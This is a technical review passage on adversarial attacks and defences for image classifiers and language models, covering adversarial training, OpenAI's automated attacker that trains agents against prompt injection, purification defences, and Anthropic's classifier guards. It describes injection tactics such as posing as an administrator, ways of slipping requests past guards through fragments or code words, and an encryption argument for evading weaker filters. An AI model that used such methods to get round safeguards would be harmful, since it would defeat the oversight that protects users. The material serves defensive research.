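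Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, writes in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026) that there is still little concrete information about what real attackers are building with AI agents. Fabian expects criminals to differ in how readily they adopt agents. Those who break into a few carefully chosen targets have reason to hold back, because an unpredictable agent could expose them, and they would lose access that was hard to get. Ransomware gangs attack in bulk, so they gain more from speed and volume than they lose in precision. These predictions mostly concern breaking into computer networks, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals attack learned systems.

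If Fabian is right, many criminals will use machine attackers without computing a gradient. A test at OpenAI's office shows what this could look like. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine, using a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by posing as a trusted administrator, a trick any con artist might think of. The simulation let it try many versions before approaching the real agent.

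### Matching the attacker to the job

| Job | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure an image classifier's robust accuracy | A gradient search adapted by an expert | People can't search pixel values by hand |
| Compare two versions of a model or defence | An automated attacker with a fixed budget | It can repeat the same procedure on both |
| Produce thousands of attacks for training | A trained attacker | People are too slow |
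| Test a new kind of product | Experienced people | Someone has to work out which goals and entry points matter |
| Check a defence that has beaten the machines | A public contest with prizes | A crowd tries ideas that one program may miss |
| Estimate the risk from ordinary criminals | Cheap, published tricks | Criminals have little reason to pay for more |

A stored collection of human attacks can show that an old weakness has returned, but it soon becomes too easy a test. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the contest on GPT-5.6, none worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red, which could adapt to the new model, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. Similarly, CAISI values contests because participants keep looking for attacks on models that already resist the known ones.

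Most developers use mixed teams because they have more than one of these jobs to do. OpenAI uses automated attackers to look for weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals exploit them (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). It still needs people for areas where GPT-Red has had less training, including long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. People and GPT-Red can also work on the same attack. A person invents it, GPT-Red searches for variations, and a person reads the successful ones to check that they are real.

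A team that has only human testers can add machines gradually. Fabian advises automating one part of an existing exercise at a time, such as gathering information about the target. After several exercises, the team can connect the parts into an agent that runs a whole attack.

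## Training the system against its attacker

In adversarial training, the developer attacks a system while it is still learning, trains it to give the right answer to each attack, and generates new attacks as the system changes. Among defences for image classifiers without a proof of robustness, adversarial training has held up best under adaptive attack. AI companies now apply the same idea to language models, using a second language model as the attacker.

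### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training tries to solve the defender's problem in the two-move game described earlier:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ, carried out on whatever the attacker found. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner search. On CIFAR-10, one of their training steps goes like this:

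1. Take a batch of images and their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with seven steps of PGD. Each step moves a pixel by 2/255, within a total budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The network is slightly different for the next batch, so the attack has to start again from scratch. Step 4 treats the worst change as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when a single change is the worst, because the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the slope of the loss at that change. PGD finds the worst change only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and a weak search can send the training in the wrong direction.

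The linear classifier from the first worked example shows what the extra steps do to the weights. It gave a cat a score of 0.5, and the attack lowered the score to −0.46. With the usual loss for a two-way classifier, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a cat, the attack raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. Training on the altered cat and on an equally difficult altered dog changes the weight for pixel i in proportion to

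(cat's pixel − dog's pixel) − 2ε · sign(wᵢ)

Ordinary training has only the first term. The second term pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight keeps growing only if its pixel's average brightness differs between cats and dogs by more than 2ε (16 brightness levels out of 255).

This also explains why making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose cats are on average five levels brighter than dogs at each of 1,000 pixels. No single pixel is much help in identifying the animal, but the 1,000 together could identify it well if their random variations are largely independent. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can reverse all these differences at once, so adversarial training makes the classifier ignore them, even though they would have helped it on unaltered images.

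### Progress on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues found that training on PGD examples lowered their large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images by about eight percentage points. A smaller network's accuracy fell further, from 92.7% to 79.4%. Their smallest networks for handwritten digits gave the same answer to every image when trained against a strong attack. Resisting the attack evidently requires a more complicated decision boundary than classifying the original images does.

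Zhang and colleagues made the trade-off explicit in 2019 with a method called TRADES. Its loss is

J(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f(x) is the network's list of probabilities and D is the KL divergence, used here to measure how far the attack moves them. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images and the second rewards stable ones. A higher β usually gives more robustness and less ordinary accuracy.

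In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that networks overfit much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images but peaked early on new ones and then declined. Stopping training at the peak matched the gains of nearly all the improved methods published since 2017. The overfitting suggested a shortage of training data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

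Gowal and colleagues (2021) addressed the shortage in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained a diffusion model on the same 50,000 images, used it to generate 100 million more, and had an ordinary classifier label them. Robust accuracy rose by nearly nine percentage points without any new photographs. They also found that unrealistic images sampled from a simple random distribution could help a little. Wang and colleagues repeated the approach in 2023 with a better diffusion model.

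| Year | Main change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD at every training step | 87% | 44% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 85% | 53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, better settings | 85% | 57% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 89% | 66% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 93% | 71% |
| 2024 | Network size and data chosen to suit the computing budget | 94% | 74% |

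The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which fitted curves to show how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. The curves showed that earlier record holders had used their computing inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% less computing for training and 70% less to run the finished network.

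The same curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that scale alone is an impractical way to get close to that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In images of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 sometimes removes so much evidence of what the image shows that the original label is no longer right. The gap between 74% and about 90% is therefore a real weakness of the network, while the remaining gap to 100% comes from a fault in the test, which assumes that permitted changes never alter the correct answer.

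Later gains on this test have been modest. Amini and colleagues reached about 75% in 2024 by suppressing small variations in the internal signals of an already trained network. Progress was faster on ImageNet, where there was more room to scale up. AdvXL (2024), which trained on about a billion web images, beat the previous record there by 11.4 percentage points.

Howe and colleagues asked a similar question about language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classification tasks such as detecting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to become robust. In every model studied, extra computing helped the attacker more than the same increase in computing for adversarial training helped the defender. The trends left open whether this would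 reverse for very large models.

### The price in computing

The training step above computes seven gradients for the PGD attack and one more to update the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary step. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to the one-step attack, but started it from a random point within the budget. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 45% accuracy under PGD.

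Training against the one-step attack is a fragile shortcut. Accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within a single pass through the data while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high, because the network has learned to resist only that attack. Developers who use this shortcut therefore have to keep testing the network with a stronger attack.

### Why a fixed collection of attacks isn't enough

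A cheaper plan is to collect attacks once and train on them. Let A be the collection, which is a small part of the permitted set S. For any weights θ,

max over δ in A of J(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the left side but doesn't necessarily lower the right side. The optimiser can reduce the loss on A by learning what those particular attacks look like. The target can then score nearly perfectly on A while the rest of S remains as dangerous as before. This happened to the CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks, to KataGo after its developer added ring positions, and to MetaSecAlign, which resisted the standard injection template but failed against an adaptive search.

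Wallace and colleagues see the same problem in the usual ways of training language models, which reward a model for resisting attacks collected from people, prompted models or real incidents. These collections are small, and a model quickly overfits to the patterns in them. Each new tool added to a product also gives attackers new places to put text, so a collection that covered last year's product may cover little of this year's.

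Old attacks are also a poor way to measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to known injections in connected services, such as mailboxes and calendars, rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 scores 100%, so the test can't show whether later models are better.

### Language models that train each other

MART (Ge et al., 2023) trains an attacking model and a target model against each other in rounds. In each round, the attacker writes prompts, and automatic graders score the target's replies. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe replies, while the target trains on safe replies to those prompts. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe replies fell by up to 84.7%, and its helpfulness on ordinary requests stayed about the same.

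Within each round, though, the attacker works against a fixed target, and the target then trains on attacks made for an earlier version of itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this delay. One language model writes an attack in one role and answers it in the other, and a separate model judges which role won. Reinforcement learning continuously updates the model that plays both roles.

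Liu and colleagues model this as a zero-sum game and prove that if every prompt has some reply the judge accepts as safe, such as a refusal, the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. The defender can always avoid losing, so the attacker can't be winning at equilibrium, and if any prompt could beat the defender, the attacker would gain by switching to it. The guarantee depends on training reaching an equilibrium, which nobody can check for a large language model, and on a judge that makes no mistakes. In their experiments, self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a frozen defender, and safer defenders than training against a frozen attacker.

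Having one model play both attacker and defender also means that the finished assistant has practised writing attacks. OpenAI uses a separate attacker, GPT-Red, only internally, so customers don't have access to its skills. Only its attacks go into the training of public models.

### How GPT-Red practises

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. It has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. To try an attack, it saves the text in a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the text at the permitted place, runs the defender, and returns the result. GPT-Red can then edit a few words of the file instead of rewriting the whole attack, or write a program that produces and tests dozens of variants. In some exercises the tool also continues the conversation, so the attack can build up over several messages.

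Wallace and colleagues tested whether trying one attack after another works better than making the same number of independent attempts. They used an untrained attacker, a model without the usual safety training, against a defender from the GPT-5 series. For the same number of queries, sequential attempts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew as queries increased.

Most of the practice scenarios began as ordinary training tasks. An agent may already have thousands of exercises in which it searches the web, reads email, calls a customer's software or edits code. Just before the agent reads something from outside, the team interrupts the exercise and lets the attacker rewrite part of what the agent will read. The defender practises resisting attacks during the work it will do for users, and each new skill that OpenAI trains provides more scenarios.

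GPT-Red can deliver some attacks as images, using an image generator to alter an advertisement on a web page or replace a scanned document. If it replaces an image that the user's task depends on, the new image must preserve the facts needed to finish the task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make slides from some downloaded market reports. One iteration then runs as follows:

1. The training program chooses this task, a starting set of files and one defender from a collection of models.
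2. It chooses the report that the attacker may edit and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent delete a directory. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the report's original text.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one when it is satisfied or runs out of time. The program discards all the trial runs.
4. The program checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
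5. It places the attack in the report, and the defender continues from there.
6. It scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

GPT-Red earns a reward if the agent deletes the directory. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and also produces the slides. Without the slides requirement, a defender could earn its reward by refusing to open any file. If the defender ignores the attack but never makes the slides, neither side earns a reward, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, unlike the one that Liu and colleagues analysed.

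In the exercises for direct injections, a system message sets a rule that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a fixed format, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break it. One side's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, the grader scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it.

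### Keeping the attacks valid and varied

An attacker under this much pressure will exploit any loosely written rule. In the jailbreak exercises, for instance, it could write the forbidden material itself and ask only for a translation. The reply would be harmful, but the user would learn nothing new from it. The program rejects such attacks, along with conversations unlike anything a user might write.

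In the exercises with system messages, some of the attacker's successes did not show that the defender had obeyed the wrong person. In one case, the rules banned emoji and other symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code wrongly counted as a violation. In another, the rules required correctly formatted data, and the attacker asked for a structure nested at least 50 levels deep, which made the defender lose count of the brackets. For its later tests, OpenAI improved the grading to remove such ambiguous cases.

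Lack of variety was a separate problem. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Reinforcement learning encourages this. Invent two kinds of attack, A and B, and two defenders:

| | First defender | Second defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Always use B | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Test the defender, then choose | 60% | 60% | 60% |

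An attacker trained only against a defender that is weakest against attack A learns to always use A and never practises attack B. If it also trains against a defender that is weakest against B, it does much better by finding out which defender it is facing. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many models, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. Varied attacks help the defenders too, because they can't do well in training by learning to recognise one trick.

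A smaller set of experiments supports training both sides together. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist that approach. Attacks began as simple attempts to override the system message and became more elaborate. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against a frozen attacker, and did so faster, even when the frozen attacker could use the query tool. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly every version of the defender, so they hadn't just adapted to the latest one. When the team trained only the attacker, that attacker did worse against unfamiliar defenders and was more likely to rely on a single strategy.

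### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive. The table shows how often Sol, the flagship, resisted attacks in several of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | 5.2% | 95.9% |
| Known injections in search results and function calls | 42.3% | 91.0% |
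| New direct injections by GPT-Red | – | 99.95% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red | – | 96.23% |

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the most striking result but also the easiest to overrate. The test replayed attacks from an earlier training run that specialised in this one technique. It shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist a known class of attack, which was the purpose of the training. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides the use of GPT-Red. Resistance to the known injections in the second row had already risen to 69.7% by GPT-5.4, partly with the help of GPT-Red's predecessors. To measure GPT-Red's share of the improvement, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks.

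In a harder test, Wallace and colleagues checked whether the training carried over to attacks and tasks that GPT-5.6 had not seen. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each field, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks out of training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, so its robustness carried over only in part. These figures don't measure how often ordinary injections succeed, because the stronger attacks were chosen for their difficulty and errors in the labels and grading made a perfect score impossible on some tests.

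In the last two rows of the table, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for GPT-5.6 and could revise them. Direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The cheaper models, Terra and Luna, resisted indirect injections slightly better than Sol, but Luna did slightly worse than Sol on the known injections, so there is no clear relationship between model size and resistance.

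These rates are per attempt, and OpenAI counts every query to the defender as an attempt, including those GPT-Red makes only to learn how the defender reacts. Counting these exploratory queries lowers the rate without making the system safer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at a rate of about 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, the test left out the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in a product, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

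The bigger gap is that Wallace and colleagues don't report testing GPT-5.6 against a new attacker trained against it. GPT-Red could adapt its text to GPT-5.6, but its weights were trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, targets with this advantage looked nearly safe until researchers trained a new attacker against the finished version. I would want to see the same test of GPT-5.6 before concluding that it resists trained attackers in general and not just GPT-Red.

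They expect a more robust model to provide a better learning signal for the next attacker, whose attacks should then make the next model more robust. This may work, but a more robust model leaves the attacker fewer successes to learn from, so each new attacker may need considerably more computing than the last.

Adversarial training made image classifiers worse at classifying unaltered images. OpenAI says that the training didn't affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities and that the model didn't become robust by refusing legitimate requests. This is plausible because an agent can often do its whole job while ignoring commands in a web page, whereas an image classifier has to stop using clues that an attacker can reverse. The cases to check are those where the user has asked the agent to follow instructions on a page, such as an installation guide.

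The improvement did not extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI found that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in conversations where attackers probe and escalate over several messages, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a similar result for the version released in August. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images, so these results are roughly what one would expect if robustness comes mainly from practising against the same kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

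### Later models and outside tests

Secondhand reports give figures for two of OpenAI's later models. *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), an article by a German IT company, says that Astra resists 99.99% of direct injections but fails in 8.5% of indirect scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that GPT-6 Sol also resists 99.99% of direct injections but fails against 2.87% of indirect ones. Taken at face value, Astra was much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol was slightly stronger. But the tests may have used different attacks or counted successes differently, so the figures don't establish a trend. In all of these reports, indirect injection succeeds far more often than direct injection.

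One reason may be that the task is clearer in a direct injection, where the target has to rank two messages from known senders. In an indirect injection, it has to distinguish information the user wants from a command a third party has placed in a document, and a good attack makes the command look like part of the user's task.

Independent tests of injection don't yet show how well GPT-Red's training worked. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models from many developers with attacks from its public contests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's.

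Those numbers aren't comparable to OpenAI's 3.77%, which is a rate per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 independent attempts could be anywhere from 3.77% to about 44%, depending on how unevenly the weakness is spread across scenarios. OpenAI also used a different attacker, a model that had trained for months on breaking OpenAI's own systems.

The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have broken leading models from every provider in realistic office tasks. It also calls its benchmark the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker shows that model failing 2.5% of the time.

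*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models tested, and FAR.AI found no such jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000. GPT-5.6's own resistance to jailbreaks had hardly changed from GPT-5.5's, so much of Sol's strength in this test may come from the safeguards around the model.

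## Adding a second model to clean or screen inputs

Adversarial training changes the target model's weights, but a developer can also leave the target unchanged and add a second model. For image classifiers, the second model usually cleans each input before the classifier receives it. For language models, it usually reads the conversation and stops it when the content looks dangerous.

### Replacing the image with a generated one

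Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, cleaned images with the generator G of a GAN that had learned only from unaltered images. Such a generator should be able to draw a digit, but not a digit with an attacker's pattern on top. To clean an image x, Defense-GAN goes through three steps:

1. It picks ten random latent codes z.
2. It adjusts each code over 200 gradient steps to bring the generated image G(z) closer to x.
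3. It gives the classifier the closest G(z) in place of x.

Defense-GAN raised the accuracy of four handwritten-digit classifier designs under a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack from 3.2–14.1% to 91.6–98.9%. Samangouei and colleagues expected the cleaning loop to hinder attackers because they would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps.

That is gradient masking, and the results already showed a sign of it. The attack had no limit on the size of the change, so it should have succeeded on every image, but it didn't. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching over latent codes for an image G(z) that was close to x but got the wrong label. They always found one, and the changes were only about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, and even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would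 pass them on unchanged.

The real Defense-GAN finds the closest image only approximately, so it shifts these examples slightly, which stops them from working. A second attack, which treated the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged, cut accuracy to 55%. Part of the remaining protection therefore came from the imprecision of the search, and a better search might have weakened the defence.

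PixelDefend, a similar cleaner built on a different generative model, did worse. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models draw far better images than the GANs of 2018, and they can clean images as well as attack them. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure. It first adds random noise ε to the image x:

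noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The diffusion model then removes the noise a little at a time, ideally along with the attacker's pattern, and the classifier labels the result.

The constant α sets the amount of noise. In the main test on CIFAR-10 it was about 0.9, which with the usual scaling of pixel values gives noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255. This noise would not mask the attack on the linear classifier from the first worked example, even though the attacker may change each pixel by only eight levels. The attack would still lower the score by about 0.91, while the noise would typically move it by only 0.09, because random changes mostly cancel out. The defence therefore depends heavily on what the diffusion model does afterwards.

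Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and unaltered images closer together, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they get close enough before the noise destroys the images. In their experiments, more noise steadily lowered accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell.

In its first tests, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size that had used no extra data kept 65.24%. DiffPure also needed no retraining for new kinds of attack. When the attack bent the image slightly instead of changing pixel values, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained against ordinary perturbations kept 4.8%.

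Later tests gave much lower figures for the same defence. *DiffAttack* and *ADBM*, in the last two rows, are discussed below.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | 46.88% | – |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | – | 45.83% |

### Why the first figure was too high

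Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, traced most of the difference to how the gradient was computed. Ordinary backpropagation stores the results of every denoising step, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory, but errors in its numerical solver can make the gradient misleading. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated directly through a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under PGD attacks, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened version.

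AutoAttack was also a poor choice for attacking a defence that uses random noise. Even with the better gradient, it left the classifier with 63.60% accuracy. Lee and Kim's PGD attack averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each of 200 steps, which took 4,000 passes through the purifier and classifier for each image.

Two other attacks support the lower figures. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to high memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients. *ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results as needed instead of storing them all.

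There was a hint of the problem in the original experiments, where robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising. They thought the randomness had strengthened the defence, but the result is equally consistent with it having weakened their attack.

A weak test can also lead a designer to make a defence worse. Another purifier, GDMP, steers the denoising so that the cleaned image stays similar to the input. Under an attack that ignored the purifier's gradient, accuracy was about 75% with or without steering. Under Lee and Kim's attack, accuracy was 38.44% without steering and 6.88% with one form of steering. This is presumably because an image that stays close to the input also keeps the attacker's changes.

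Purification still has some value. Lee and Kim's version, which cleans each image eight times, kept 55.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, their purifier was slightly more accurate, at 42.15% against 39.11% for adversarial training, but the attack on it had only 20 steps.

Adding a diffusion purifier to an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences helped, but they had used a weaker test.

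Researchers still disagree about how to handle randomness in these tests, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, so a purifier's high AutoAttack score is still weak evidence that it is robust.

### Training a guard on generated examples

A guard for a language model only has to decide whether to block a dangerous message, not repair it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. The researchers focused on these because someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to carry out a long process such as making a chemical weapon.

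The guards learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic turns the list into a guard in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks.
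3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. Developers fine-tune two language models on the results and on a large pool of harmless conversations. One checks the user's message and the other checks the reply.

After each token the target model writes, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate gets too high. The list includes permitted topics because a guard trained only on forbidden ones would block too much ordinary chemistry.

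Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. They estimated that participants spent 3,000 hours or more on the attacks. None of the participants' reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard raised an alarm.

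The first version refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. The second version was more tolerant and covered only chemical weapons. On a set of jailbreaks held back from training, the guard cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. It also raised refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The two results can't be combined into one strong claim because they come from different versions of the defence. People who could adapt their attacks tested the version that refused too much, while the practical version faced attacks generated automatically for the test. The 95% figure therefore comes from a static test, and static tests have overestimated many defences.

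### The 2026 guard

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two ways around the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long message and have the target reassemble it. They could also agree on code words in the prompt, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. Such disguises also make the target's answers less useful to the attacker. On a difficult science exam, two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between those two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce performance less.

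Anthropic first changed the system so that one classifier read the prompt and reply together. This took more compute, so the next version put a lightweight classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the compute-heavy one.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which works like the linear classifier in the first worked example but takes the target's internal signals as input instead of pixels. The target has already computed those signals, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters uses 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters uses 8 billion.

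Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. It also gives the most weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. Otherwise, it would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless. In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the guard combines the two scores.

The table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Computation is relative to the earlier guard, not to the target.

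| Guard | Human attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Computation | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the earlier guard added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%. It refuses about one in every 2,000 requests.

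There is weaker evidence that the final version is harder to break. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also used different targets and, in some cases, different questions and prizes. Still, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

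Experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Researchers have since reported automated attacks on such guards.

### Can a weaker filter ever be enough?

Better training may not fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering prompts and replies. A filter with less computing power than the target model can miss content that the model can interpret.

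A time-lock puzzle illustrates the idea. An attacker multiplies two large primes to get N, picks a number a, and computes a key by squaring a over and over, T times, keeping only the remainder after division by N:

key = a^(2^T) mod N

Someone who knows the primes can compute the key quickly. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the T squarings one after another. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the key and sends it with the puzzle, but not the primes.

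Suppose T is one million and the filter has time for only 100,000 squarings. It can't distinguish the encrypted forbidden request from an encrypted cake recipe, so it has to block both or let both through. A target with time for a million squarings can decrypt the request and encrypt its answer with the same key to get the answer past a filter on replies.

This kind of argument shows that evasion is possible in principle, but not that it is easy against today's systems. To decrypt the request, a language model would have to do a long calculation without a mistake, and even much simpler disguises sharply reduced Opus 4's exam score. An agent with a terminal could run a program to decrypt the request, but a guard that also read the terminal's output might then see the decrypted text.

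A filter can also block everything it can't read. Few customers need to send encrypted puzzles, so blocking them would do little harm, but this doesn't help if the attacker can hide the request in ordinary-looking text. The argument doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the target, but using one roughly doubles the cost.

The argument also concerns filters with only black-box access to the target. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 guard reads the target's internal signals, which might reveal the request once the target has decrypted it. Whether a simple linear probe would reliably detect the request is an open question.

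### When two screens are better than one

A second model helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two screens each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss the same attacks, the second screen adds nothing and 5% still get through. In general, when each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

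p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that pass both screens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

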